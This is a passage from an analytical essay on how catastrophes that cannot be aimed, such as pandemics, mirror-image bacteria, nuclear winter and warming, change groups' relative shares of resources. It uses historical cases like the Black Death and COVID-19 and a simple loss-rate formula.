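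Stuxnet, which sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and was discovered in 2010, also spread to about 100,000 computers in many countries. Its creators designed it to do damage only where it found the specific industrial equipment used at Natanz, so most other owners of infected machines lost little more than the time it took to clean them.

### Why contagion defeats aim

Nobody has found a way to give a disease such an exact trigger. Epidemiologists describe contagion by the reproduction number R, the average number of people each case infects. If R is below 1, each original case leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1−R) cases in all. That is two cases if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9, so whoever chooses the original victims still has some control over who falls ill.

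Above 1, the sum has no limit, and the epidemic grows until it runs short of people to infect. If people mix evenly and do nothing to protect themselves, the fraction z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

1 − z = e^(−Rz).

For R = 2, z is about 0.8. The equation does not include where the epidemic began, so the choice of first victims affects only who falls ill earliest. Real people do not mix evenly, and closed borders or good hospitals can spare one country much of what another suffers. But the potential victims control these protections, not the person who started the epidemic. By 11 March 2020, ten weeks after China reported the first cases of Covid-19, the World Health Organization had counted infections in 114 countries.

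Two Cold War episodes show the difference that contagion makes. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and that livestock had died along the same line up to about 50 kilometres away. Because anthrax rarely passes between people, the outbreak went no further. In 1977, an influenza strain almost identical to strains from the 1950s appeared in China and the Soviet Union. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The strain spread around the world within about a year, and its descendants circulated until 2009.

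A contagious agent can still infect only certain species. In 1952, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, introduced the rabbit disease myxomatosis to his walled estate west of Paris to reduce the number of rabbits there. The disease did not harm people or cattle, but it spread beyond the walls within weeks. In about two years, it killed most of the wild rabbits in France and reached Britain.

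### Military doubts and the renunciations of 1969–1972

In 1942, Japan's army spread cholera, plague and other diseases in the Chinese province of Zhejiang and then sent its own troops through the area. According to the historian Sheldon Harris, a captured Japanese soldier told American interrogators that more than 10,000 Japanese had fallen ill and over 1,700 had died, mostly of cholera. Those numbers rest on one prisoner's account, but the risk of spreading disease in an area that an army then has to occupy is clear.

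The United States stockpiled biological weapons from the 1940s to 1969, but its planners mostly chose agents that rarely or never pass from person to person, such as those that cause anthrax and tularaemia. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons altogether, citing their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He gave up toxins too a few months later. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972.

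The biological weapons that Nixon renounced were mostly not contagious, and his advisers had reasons other than contagion for giving them up. Nuclear weapons already deterred attacks on the United States. Biological weapons were poorly suited to the battlefield because they took days to make anyone ill and depended on the weather. If they became a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, poorer countries would gain more from them than the United States would. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still preferred to keep the option open. The choice of mostly non-contagious agents for the stockpile is better evidence than the renunciation that soldiers distrusted weapons that spread by themselves.

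Not every government shared that distrust. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which included smallpox and plague. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that planners kept contagious agents for distant targets such as American cities and meant to use others closer to home. They were relying on distance to confine the disease to the target, with vaccination as a second defence. Distance was a poor defence because passenger jets could carry infected people to the Soviet Union.

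### Mirror-image life

Smallpox infects only humans, and myxomatosis mainly rabbits. Since 2024, a group of biologists has warned about an organism that might not be limited to particular host species.

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms have the same atoms in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and the molecules of living things recognise each other by shape. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to the way her left glove won't fit her right hand.

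Chemists already make mirror-image molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist who works on them, notes that mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories. These molecules cannot reproduce, but a mirror bacterium, whose chiral molecules would all be reversed, could. None exists, and none could evolve from present life, since evolution would have to reverse all those molecules at once. Glickstein (2026) suggests in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in ten to thirty years.

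Mirror life once seemed safe as well as interesting. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life would be a closed system that neither affected other life nor caught its diseases. Church and 37 co-authors later wrote *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. The paper concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. Some members of the group had long hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

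Adamala and colleagues fear, first, that the immune system might not respond well to mirror microbes. The body's first line of defence detects microbes with receptors that bind to typical microbial molecules. Nearly all of these molecules are chiral, meaning they differ from their mirror images, so the receptors would probably miss the mirror versions. The slower line of defence, which produces antibodies, can in principle recognise almost any shape, but it usually needs a signal from the first. It also needs immune cells to cut up the intruder's proteins and display the pieces. The researchers cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies.

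Ordinary pathogens have evolved tools for invading particular hosts, which probably wouldn't work for a mirror bacterium, but it might not need them. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If the immune system failed to clear a mirror bacterium, even one that grew slowly and made no toxins could multiply until its numbers harmed the host. Other animals and plants also rely on chiral molecules to recognise microbes, so the same thing could happen in a great many species.

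Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare this with rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the human immune system. Two of these disorders kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more defences than either one disables. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because some defences do not depend on chirality. Immune cells can swallow latex beads, for example, and could use reactive chemicals to attack whatever they swallowed. Such defences might make up for part of the loss if they work independently of the impaired ones, but if each step depends on the one before, a single failure could disable the whole chain.

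### Growth without enemies

Outside the body, whether a mirror bacterium spreads depends on whether it multiplies faster than it dies. It would find less to eat, because it could not easily use many of the chiral nutrients in nature. But fewer things would kill it. Viruses, which kill more bacteria than anything else does, could not reproduce in it, and the single-celled organisms that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting it.

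Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay level. A mirror strain that is short of food divides half as often. If its death rate falls to 0.3 a day because most of its enemies cannot harm it, the population still grows at a rate of 0.2 a day and doubles about every three and a half days. If its death rate falls only to 0.6 a day, it dies out. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

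Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to win this race in some places. Natural selection would quickly favour any mutant that made better use of the surrounding food, but predators would gain little from adapting to mirror prey until it was common. Animals, travellers and ocean currents could carry the bacteria elsewhere. Many arrivals would fail, but each population that took hold might be nearly impossible to remove. Cooper and Sweere also mention that mirror DNA was still detectable in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. This is evidence that the molecules are durable, but living cells can also die of cold or drying out, and chirality hardly affects those risks.

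A government could not exempt its own wheat, cattle or citizens from the risk, because they have the same chirality as everyone else's. TSL, a plant-research laboratory in Norwich, compares a plant's immune receptors to locks that a mirror-image key would not turn, and warns that the effect would be devastating if major food crops were susceptible. The technical report, which Hanks quotes in *The Debrief*, raises the possibility that losing a few keystone species would disrupt whole ecosystems.

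Countermeasures would protect some people and places. A few existing antibiotics should still work because they do not depend on chirality. But antibiotics normally work alongside the immune system, and Cooper and Sweere point out that every patient might be like someone whose immune system had failed. Engineered viruses could reduce the bacteria's numbers locally. In a well-mixed population, however, a specialised predator cannot eliminate its prey, because its numbers collapse when the prey becomes scarce.

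Laboratories would have to contain mirror bacteria perfectly, because a single escape that took hold might be permanent. Doctors can contain a rare escape of most other pathogens. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 incidents worldwide between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed people to dangerous pathogens, mostly by accident. Adamala and colleagues think built-in safeguards would not solve the problem either, because someone else could later make a version without them.

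### Who disputes the risk

The biochemist Andrew Ellington disagrees that mirror bacteria would reproduce faster than they die. He told Scientific American that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". The chemist David Perrin thinks the *Science* article exaggerates the danger and underrates both the immune response and existing drugs, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

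Zhu adds a reason to expect a stronger immune response, from a letter by Ratmir Derda and colleagues. Bacteria contain complex sugars whose chirality is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA, so the immune system might react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than experiments with isolated mirror proteins suggest. There are also early signs that vaccines could help. In preliminary work that Wang (2026) presented in *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life*, mice made antibodies against mirror-image protein fragments attached to other molecules. Whether such antibodies would protect an animal from infection is unknown.

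These objections are serious because a catastrophe would require several defences to fail together. Adamala and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. But nobody has shown that the remaining defences would be enough. Researchers can test some of the disputed steps without a mirror organism, for instance by measuring how immune cells respond to mirror molecules or how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients.

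Zhu's main argument is that it is too early to restrict research. His laboratory needed nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein, and nobody has yet built even an ordinary living cell from separate parts. He compares restrictions now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He would let rules develop with the science and treat the first ordinary cell built from parts as a checkpoint, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build, which would leave time to legislate.

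RAND researchers reject this approach in a strategy published in July 2026. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, they see few reliable warning signs and think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND's *Mirror Life* adds that the knowledge needed to reproduce the organism could spread quickly. If the researchers are right, electricity is a poor comparison, because engineers could switch off a dangerous power line and learn from the accident. Zhu's evidence is a good reason to think there is time, but it has little bearing on how bad a release would be.

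Both sides have a stake in the debate. Restrictions could affect Zhu's field. Jolien Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the *Science* article and sponsored the session at which Wang spoke. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate at the World Health Organization, links the recent campaign to philanthropies concerned with existential risk and the long-term future.

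### What scientific and international bodies have decided

There is more agreement about mirror organisms than about the research that might lead to them. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from John Glass, another of the 38 authors, who said that pretty much everyone agrees on that. Zhu has joined more than a dozen researchers who are drafting a voluntary commitment not to create anything of either chirality that could endanger health or the environment.

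Adamala and colleagues wanted funders to refuse support for work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and governments to consider controls on some of the steps towards them, while research on useful mirror molecules continued. Scientists discussed these proposals at several meetings in 2025, including one in Manchester in September. Later that month, the US National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington at the Fund's request. The workshop's record, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), reports participants' individual views and makes no joint recommendation. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Another thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk, while James Smith of the Fund wanted unambiguous technical milestones at which work would stop. Ellington had doubts about the danger but suggested a possible red line well short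 of a living cell.

The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board took a firmer position in March 2026 in *Mirror Life*. *Mirror Life* rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It recommends a global forum to define red lines before mirror life becomes feasible. The Board cannot bind governments. At the debate in Geneva, Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Swiss foundation for science diplomacy, argued for a few clear, narrow prohibitions instead of a framework that tried to anticipate every danger.

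*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments had not set out any policy on mirror life by July 2026. The RAND strategy urges the United States to begin with China and other scientific powers, since an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. It also considers why some people might develop mirror life anyway. They may not believe the warnings, or they may believe they can control the risks. Others may assume that mirror life would make a controllable weapon, although they would have no way to keep it out of their own fields and hospitals.

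## How a general catastrophe changes shares when losses are uneven

In the calculations so far, damage that nobody could aim took the same fraction of every group's holdings, so shares stayed the same. Real damage is rarely so even. If mirror bacteria reached every country, one with large food stores and good hospitals would probably lose less than one with neither. When losses are uneven, groups that lose a smaller fraction of their holdings gain share from those that lose a larger fraction, even if nobody aimed the damage.

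### The loss-rate rule

Let total resources be 1, and suppose that group i has share sᵢ and loses a fraction dᵢ of what it holds, its loss rate. It keeps sᵢ(1−dᵢ). All groups together keep 1−D, where D is the average loss rate, with each group weighted by its share. The group's new share is therefore

sᵢ(1−dᵢ)/(1−D).

If every group has the same loss rate, dᵢ equals D and no share changes. Otherwise the group's share changes by

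sᵢ(D−dᵢ)/(1−D),

so it gains share if it loses less than the average and loses share if it loses more. The groups can be households, classes, countries, or people on one side and AI systems, which no pathogen can infect, on the other.

| | Resources before | Loss rate | Resources after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50% | 25 | 50% | 41.0% |
| B | 30 | 40% | 18 | 30% | 29.5% |
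| C | 20 | 10% | 18 | 20% | 29.5% |
| All | 100 | 39% | 61 | 100% | 100% |

C has lost two units, but its share has grown by almost half. B's loss is close to the average, so its share hardly changes.

Two groups can be compared without considering any others. The ratio of group i's holdings to group j's is multiplied by (1−dᵢ)/(1−dⱼ), which I call the shift between the two groups. For C and B, the shift is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so C goes from holding two thirds as much as B to holding the same amount. A shift of 1 means that the two groups' relative position is unchanged.

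The shift depends on the catastrophe's severity as well as on the gap between the loss rates. If one group loses 10% and another 20%, the ratio of the first group's share to the second's is multiplied by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If they lose 80% and 90%, the gap is still ten points, but the ratio doubles. Small differences in survival can therefore change the groups' ranking a lot after a nearly total catastrophe, though uneven losses hardly affect it after a mild one.

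### Why equal loss rates can still shift influence

People have to eat before they can use their resources for anything else. Suppose two villages with equal populations hold 60 and 10 units, and each needs 5 to feed its people. They have 55 and 5 units to spare, which they could use to buy land or hire soldiers, so the smaller village has 8.3% of the spare resources. Then a flood destroys 40% of what each village owns, leaving them with 36 and 6. The smaller village still has a seventh of the total, but the villages now have 31 and 1 to spare, so its share of the spare resources has fallen to 3.1%. If the flood had destroyed half of what each owned, the smaller village would have had nothing to spare, and after one more bad season it might have had to sell its fields to the larger one for food.

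This effect depends on the villages' needs staying the same. A plague leaves fewer people to feed from the same fields, while a failed harvest leaves the same number of people with less food. The two can therefore have opposite effects on the poor.

Groups may also recover at different speeds. Suppose two countries have 50 units each and both lose 60%, leaving 20 each. One then grows by 5% a year and the other by 3%, perhaps because its ports went undredged and silted up. After twenty years, they have about 53 and 36 units, and a 50–50 division has become roughly 60–40. The slower country may eventually catch up, but in the meantime the faster one can use its advantage to take territory or markets that it keeps.

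### The Black Death

The plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 killed around 40% of Europe's people in five years. It left land, livestock and buildings intact, which is why Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, treat it as a comparatively pure shock to population. They put mortality at about 55% in England and 50% in Italy, but at 20–35% in the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal. If a country lost 25% of its people while England lost 55%, the ratio of its population to England's rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

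Neighbouring cities could differ even more. Trento lost about 80% of its people and Verona 45%, so Verona's population relative to Trento's rose by a factor of about 2.75. Jedwab and colleagues found very few characteristics that explained why some cities suffered more than others. Large, crowded or well-connected cities did not have higher death rates than the rest, so the uneven losses did not consistently favour one type of city.

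Migrants then replaced many of the dead. Barcelona regained its old population in five years and Venice in 25, although Venice had lost 60%. For Florence, Jedwab and colleagues give thirty years in one passage and many centuries in another. Winchester had at least 5,000 inhabitants before the plague and 3,000 in 1377, and never recovered. By 1500, the average city was back to its former size regardless of how many people it had lost. Location affected a city's rank for longer than the death rate did. Cities on coasts, on rivers or where old Roman roads met recovered faster, and Hamburg grew while Narbonne shrank to insignificance.

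The plague also changed the relative positions of classes. Alfani, in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*, sets out the usual explanation with a model of a farming economy. Output Y depends on land R, labour L and technology A:

Y = A × R^α × L^β, with α + β = 1.

The rent on an acre equals the output that one more acre would add, and wages are set the same way for workers. The ratio of rent per acre to the wage per worker is then (α/β) × (L/R), so it falls by 40% if 40% of the workers die. Economic historians use this ratio to measure inequality because the rich live on rent and the poor on wages.

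In the model, however, workers as a class receive the same fraction β of output regardless of their number, so the survivors divide an unchanged share among fewer people. If landowners die at the same rate, each surviving landowner also has more land. Labour's share rises only if land is a poor substitute for labour, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. The model sets it at 1, but Jedwab and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.6 for England between 1200 and 1750. With that value, losing 40% of the workforce would raise labour's share of output from, say, 50% to about 58%.

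Wages rose in much of Europe after the Black Death, though not everywhere at once. In England, crops went unharvested, building stopped, and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fell by about 20% in two years. The government capped pay in 1349, which held wages down for most of the next decade. In Florence, an unskilled builder's real wage rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350, but rural labourers nearby became poorer because the price of basic goods had soared.

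These wage figures have a serious weakness, because they come mostly from large building sites and large farms and do not include the number of days worked. By the mid-fifteenth century, the English had about forty holidays a year that did not fall on a Sunday, up from 20–27 before the plague. The historian John Hatcher doubts that an average labourer could find 250 days' work a year at the rates in the records, so incomes probably rose less than wages did.

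Tax registers give better evidence about shares because they list what each household owned. Alfani and his colleagues used Italian registers to calculate the Gini index, which is 0 when all households own the same amount and close to 1 when one household owns nearly everything. The index fell from 0.703 in 1325 to 0.487 in 1356 in the city of Prato, and from 0.556 in 1330 to 0.357 in 1350 in the village of Santa Maria Impruneta. Jedwab and colleagues, citing Alfani's work on Florence and Savoy, report that the richest tenth owned 65–70% of all wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50% by 1450. The other nine tenths went from owning about half as much as the richest tenth to owning about as much, so their wealth relative to the richest tenth roughly doubled.

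Inheritance law helped reduce inequality after the plague. Families usually divided an estate among the heirs, and many heirs suddenly owned fields or houses they could not use. They sold them when labourers had more money than before, so some labourers bought property for the first time. The effect was neither universal nor permanent. In the French city of Albi, the Gini index fell only from 0.637 to 0.628, and in Prato it was above its pre-plague level by 1402.

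### Where labour did not gain

Spain was thinly settled before the Black Death, and land was plentiful. Plague deaths shrank markets and reduced trade, and income per person fell. Alfani reports that income inequality grew for about forty years, even though fewer people had died in Spain than in most of western Europe.

Egyptian farming depended on canals, which took the same amount of work to maintain however many people lived beside them. When the plague left too few workers, the canals fell into disrepair, fields flooded and some farmers turned to banditry. Alfani sees a spike in Cairo's wages after the plague, while Jedwab and colleagues cite a decline there from the later fourteenth century. The two accounts are compatible if the workers' gain was brief.

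Scarce labour also gives landlords a reason to stop workers from leaving. In England, about half the population were serfs in 1300, unable to leave their lords freely. The proportion fell to 35% by 1400 and to almost nothing by 1500, because peasants left for farms and towns that offered better terms. Eastern Europe had fewer towns to escape to, and after 1500 lords there imposed serfdom or made it harsher. Jedwab and colleagues describe a model by Alexander Wolitzky and Daron Acemoglu in which scarcity raises the value of coerced labour but also improves workers' alternatives, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

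A later plague, in 1629–30, killed 30–35% of the people of northern Italy, including about 59% of Padua's and 62% of Verona's. Neither city became noticeably more equal. Alfani compares them with Cherasco, a town in Piedmont that escaped the plague entirely, and finds no apparent difference in the trend in inequality. Annual records from Ivrea show that inequality fell during the epidemic, but the fall had been reversed by 1632. By then, rich families had adopted legal arrangements that kept estates from being divided among heirs. Wages did not rise either, even in Milan, where 46% of the population had died. Alfani suggests that cities had lost so many skilled workers and employers that the demand for labour fell along with the supply.

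The same epidemic could leave shares within Verona almost unchanged while reducing Italy's share of Europe's textile trade. All the English plagues of the seventeenth century together killed 8–10% of the population of 1600, a far smaller share than northern Italy lost in one outbreak. Italian manufacturers faced competitors in England and the Low Countries who had kept most of their workers.

### The Americas after 1492

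After Europeans arrived in the Americas, they and the indigenous population differed most in their immunity. Most Spanish adults had survived smallpox as children and could not catch it again, while nobody in the Americas had been exposed to the virus before. Alfani reports that smallpox, measles, typhus and other diseases may have helped reduce the population of densely settled areas such as Mexico by over 80%, though historians still dispute the numbers.

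The loss-rate rule gives an idea of how much share such a disease could transfer by itself. Suppose newcomers are 1% of a population and lose 5% of their number, while everyone else loses 80%. The ratio of newcomers to everyone else rises by a factor of 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, but newcomers are still only 4.6% of the survivors. Unequal immunity can therefore multiply a small group's share several times, but it cannot explain how the Spanish came to own the land and rule the country. For that they needed armies, native allies and the seizure of property.

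Conquest also kept the survivors from gaining the way many European labourers had. In central Mexico, real wages stagnated throughout the sixteenth century, even though the shortage of workers should have raised them. They began to rise only in the early seventeenth, after the authorities had loosened their control of the labour market. Walter Scheidel, a historian of inequality whom Alfani quotes, thinks forced labour probably held wages down.

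It is hard to say how many people disease would have killed without the conquest. Smallpox weakened the Aztec capital before Cortés besieged it in 1521, and it killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. But people whom the Spanish had driven from their homes, starved or worked to exhaustion were also more likely to die of an infection. Hispaniola gives some idea of the effect of conquest alone. A Spanish count in 1514 found only about 26,000 native people there, while most estimates for 1492 are in the hundreds of thousands or higher, and smallpox did not reach the island until late 1518. Other diseases may have arrived earlier, so conquest may not account for the whole decline. The 80% figure for Mexico combines the effects of disease and conquest, and a virus released without an invasion might have killed a smaller proportion.

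### Nuclear winter

A nuclear war destroys its targets, but soot from burning cities could also damage harvests in countries that took no part. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes simulations in which crop calories fall by 7% after a small war between India and Pakistan and by about 90% after a war between the United States and Russia. Countries far from the equator would suffer most because they already have short growing seasons and would cool more.

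The modellers calculated how six quantities of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would change temperature, sunlight and rain. They then ran the results through models of crops, pasture and fisheries. The table shows how much less food would be available in each country in the second year than in 2010 if all food trade stops and farmers keep feeding their animals as before. The 47-million-tonne case represents a war between India and Pakistan with 500 weapons, and the 150-million-tonne case a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400. The share columns apply the loss-rate rule, with each country's earlier share of the world's food set to 1.

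| | Food lost, 47 million tonnes | New share | Food lost, 150 million tonnes | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 20% | 1.58 | 85% | 0.79 |
| India | 22% | 1.54 | 67% | 1.78 |
| France | 29% | 1.39 | 98% | 0.09 |
| United Kingdom | 72% | 0.55 | 89% | 0.59 |
| China | 84% | 0.32 | 99.5% | 0.03 |
| United States | 86% | 0.27 | 99% | 0.06 |
| Russia | 91% | 0.18 | 99% | 0.05 |
| World | 49% | 1 | 81% | 1 |

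The table counts only losses from soot. It leaves out what the bombs would do to India and Pakistan, which appear in it to gain from fighting each other. In the 47-million-tonne case, explosions and fires would kill about 164 million people before any famine. For countries far from the fighting, the table's losses are a fair guide to the effect on food.

In the larger war, Britain loses 89% of its food and the United States about 99%. These losses differ by only ten percentage points, but Britain keeps 11% of its food and the United States 1.2%, so Britain's share grows about ninefold relative to that of the United States. At this level of destruction, small errors in the model could greatly change the shares. If the United States kept 3% instead of 1.2%, its share would be two and a half times as large.

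A country with a larger share of the world's food could still have too little to feed its people. In the worst case, India's share rises by 78%, but its supply falls to a third of its previous level. The modellers estimate that more than five billion people worldwide could starve.

Subsistence matters in smaller wars too. Rich countries feed much of their grain to animals, and people could eat that grain in a shortage. After the smallest war, which produces 5 million tonnes of soot, the United States could have 71% more food than in 2010 if it stopped exporting and people ate half the animal feed. India, which has much less feed to divert, would have about 1% less. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the United States would be 79% short even with this reserve.

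How well these figures reflect real shares depends on whether countries would stop trading. If they distributed food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops they now feed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone with 47 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. The modellers think equal distribution is unlikely, and they seem right, since governments restrict food exports after much smaller shocks. The simulations also leave out remedies such as hardier crops, greenhouses and food grown without sunlight, and problems such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. Australia does well because its wheat would tolerate the cooling, though it would probably receive many refugees.

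A more basic dispute is over how long the soot would stay in the air. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional war and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out within weeks. Alan Robock and other supporters of the nuclear winter theory replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel for a firestorm. Nobody can settle this by experiment. If Reisner is right, countries outside a regional war would lose much less food and would be more like bystanders in a targeted attack.

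### Warming since the 1960s

Climate change can harm some countries and benefit others. In *Global warming has increased global economic inequality*, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2019) estimated how rich each country would have been without human-caused warming. They used climate models to estimate what past temperatures would have been, and historical data on how economies grow in warmer and cooler years. Warm years tend to go with faster growth in cold countries and slower growth in hot ones, so the same global warming can make Norway richer and India poorer.

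Quartz's *A new Stanford study shows the economic cost of climate change is* reports that output per person was 31% lower in India than it would have been without warming, 29% lower in Nigeria and 25% lower in Brazil. It was 34% higher in Norway and 32% higher in Canada, and changed little in the United States and China. The rule still works if a gain is counted as a negative loss, which makes Norway's loss rate −34%. The average Norwegian's income relative to the average Indian's is then 1.34/0.69 times what it would otherwise have been, or almost double. Across all countries, Diffenbaugh and Burke found that warming had increased inequality by about 25%.

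These comparisons are with an imagined cooler world, so they do not imply that India became poorer. Incomes in India and China grew enormously in this period, and inequality between countries fell. Diffenbaugh and Burke claim that inequality would have fallen further in the cooler world.

The size of the effect depends heavily on whether a hot year lowers a country's output permanently or only in that year. Suppose every year is hot enough to reduce a country's output by 1%. After fifty years, the country is 1% poorer if the losses don't carry over and 39% poorer if they accumulate, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. Diffenbaugh and Burke's large estimates depend on losses that accumulate. In 2021, the economists Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton compared 800 versions of the relationship between temperature and output and found that the data could not show which kind of effect was right.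 The versions without lasting effects on growth implied much smaller damage.

The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Global economic inequality* points out that the study also leaves out the cost of disasters and the effects of adaptation. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Additional heat reduces harvests and makes outdoor work harder in places that are already hot, and most of the poorest countries are hot. It is still unclear whether that has made India 31% poorer or only a few per cent poorer.

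### COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, Walter Russell Mead applied the loss-rate argument to the great powers in an essay for the Hoover Institution. He wrote that everyone would lose, but that powers that limited their losses might improve their relative position. He expected the United States to do well because of its resources, diverse economy and strong capital markets. He thought that the European Union would be busy holding itself together and that China's dependence on foreign trade would be a weakness.

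The first year supported his view of Europe but not of China. In 2020, output fell by about 2% in the United States and by about 6% in both the euro area and India. It grew by about 2% in China, where factories soon reopened and exported masks and laptops to people stuck at home. World output fell by about 3%, so China's share of world output rose by about a twentieth.

China would have gained share in 2020 even without the pandemic, because its economy had been growing faster than average. Comparing each economy with its forecast from before the pandemic gives a better measure of the pandemic's effect. In January 2020, the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 2% in the United States, 6% in China, 1.3% in the euro area and 5.8% in India. The United States and China each ended the year about 4% below forecast, the euro area about 7% and India about 11%. The ratio between the US and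 Chinese economies was therefore almost exactly what the forecasts had implied.

Shares then also depended on how fast each economy recovered. By 2023, American output had caught up with its pre-pandemic forecast, but China's had not. China had kept strict lockdowns until late 2022, and it also had a property slump that had little to do with the virus. Over longer periods, it is harder to tell which changes in share the pandemic caused.

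Within countries, the losses fell more heavily on the poor. In the pandemic's first year, *Pandemics and inequality* (Alfani, 2020) predicted that COVID-19 would increase inequality, because well-paid people could more often work from home and the virus would kill too few people to make labour scarce. Many governments then paid wages or sent cheques to households, which limited the immediate damage to poor families' incomes.

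### How near the losses came to being even

The shifts are only roughly comparable across cases, because four concern people, income or output, one concerns property and one concerns food.

| | Groups compared | What they had | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2020 | United States and China | Output | 1.0 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | United States and India | Output | 1.1 |
| Black Death | A country that lost a quarter of its people and England | Population | 1.7 |
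| Warming, 1961–2010 | Norway and India | Output per person | 1.9, if losses accumulate |
| Black Death | The poorer nine tenths and the richest tenth in Florence and Savoy | Property | 2 |
| Nuclear winter, 150 million tonnes of soot | India and the United States | Food | 28 |

COVID-19 came closest to preserving the shares of the large economies, but it also destroyed the least. When losses are around 5%, even a group that loses twice as much as another hardly changes its relative position. When people imagine everyone losing most of what they have, they are picturing something closer to the Black Death or a severe nuclear winter. The Black Death changed shares, and a severe nuclear winter would too.

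The best example of a heavy loss that left shares stable is northern Italy after the plague of 1629–30. About a third of the people died, but property remained divided among households much as before, because rich families had spent nearly three centuries arranging their affairs so that a plague would not break up their estates.

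## Private gains from actions that damage everyone

Many people who damage everyone do so unintentionally. A power company burns coal to sell electricity, and the resulting warming affects the company and its customers along with the rest of the world. Economists call such side effects externalities. This section covers shared damage, a kind of externality in which one group acts for its own benefit and harms every group, including itself.

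### When a harmful action pays

Suppose a group holds h units and all groups together hold T. The group takes an action that brings it b units and destroys a fraction d of what every group already has, including itself. The group ends with h(1−d) + b, and the total becomes T(1−d) + b.

The actor's share rises if b is greater than zero. Evenly spread damage leaves shares unchanged, and only the actor receives b. To become richer as well, the actor needs b to exceed its own loss, dh. The world as a whole becomes poorer if b is less than the combined loss, dT. An action therefore pays the actor and harms the whole when

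dh < b < dT.

For a small group, dh is close to zero, so almost any gain exceeds it. The table shows the range for an action that reduces everyone's holdings by 2% in a world of 100 units.

| Actor's resources | Actor's own loss | Gains that enrich the actor but shrink the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | Between 0.02 and 2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | Between 0.2 and 2 |
| 50 | 1 | Between 1 and 2 |
| 100 | 2 | None |

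A group that cares only about its share would accept an even smaller gain. If it starts with 10 units, it would accept a gain of just 0.1, because its share would rise to 10.1% even though the damage would leave it with 9.9 units.

The same arithmetic explains why small groups gain most from neglecting public goods, such as disease surveillance, that protect everyone, including those who don't pay. Suppose spending 0.8 units would prevent a 2% loss for everybody. A group with 50 units would otherwise lose 1 unit, so it pays. A group with 10 would lose only 0.2, so it waits for someone else to pay, and its share grows slightly when the larger group does. In 1966, the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found this pattern in NATO, whose larger members tended to spend a larger proportion of their income on defence.

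### What happens when everyone copies it

Ten groups hold 10 units each. Any of them can take an action that gains it 0.8 units but destroys 2% of every group's holdings, including its own. If one group acts, it loses 0.2 units and gains 0.8, ending with 10.6, while the others fall to 9.8 each. The others can protect their shares by doing the same. If all ten act, ten losses of 2% reduce each group's 10 units to 8.17, and its gain of 0.8 brings it to 8.97.

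| Groups that act | Each group that acts | Each group that refrains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 (10%) | 100 |
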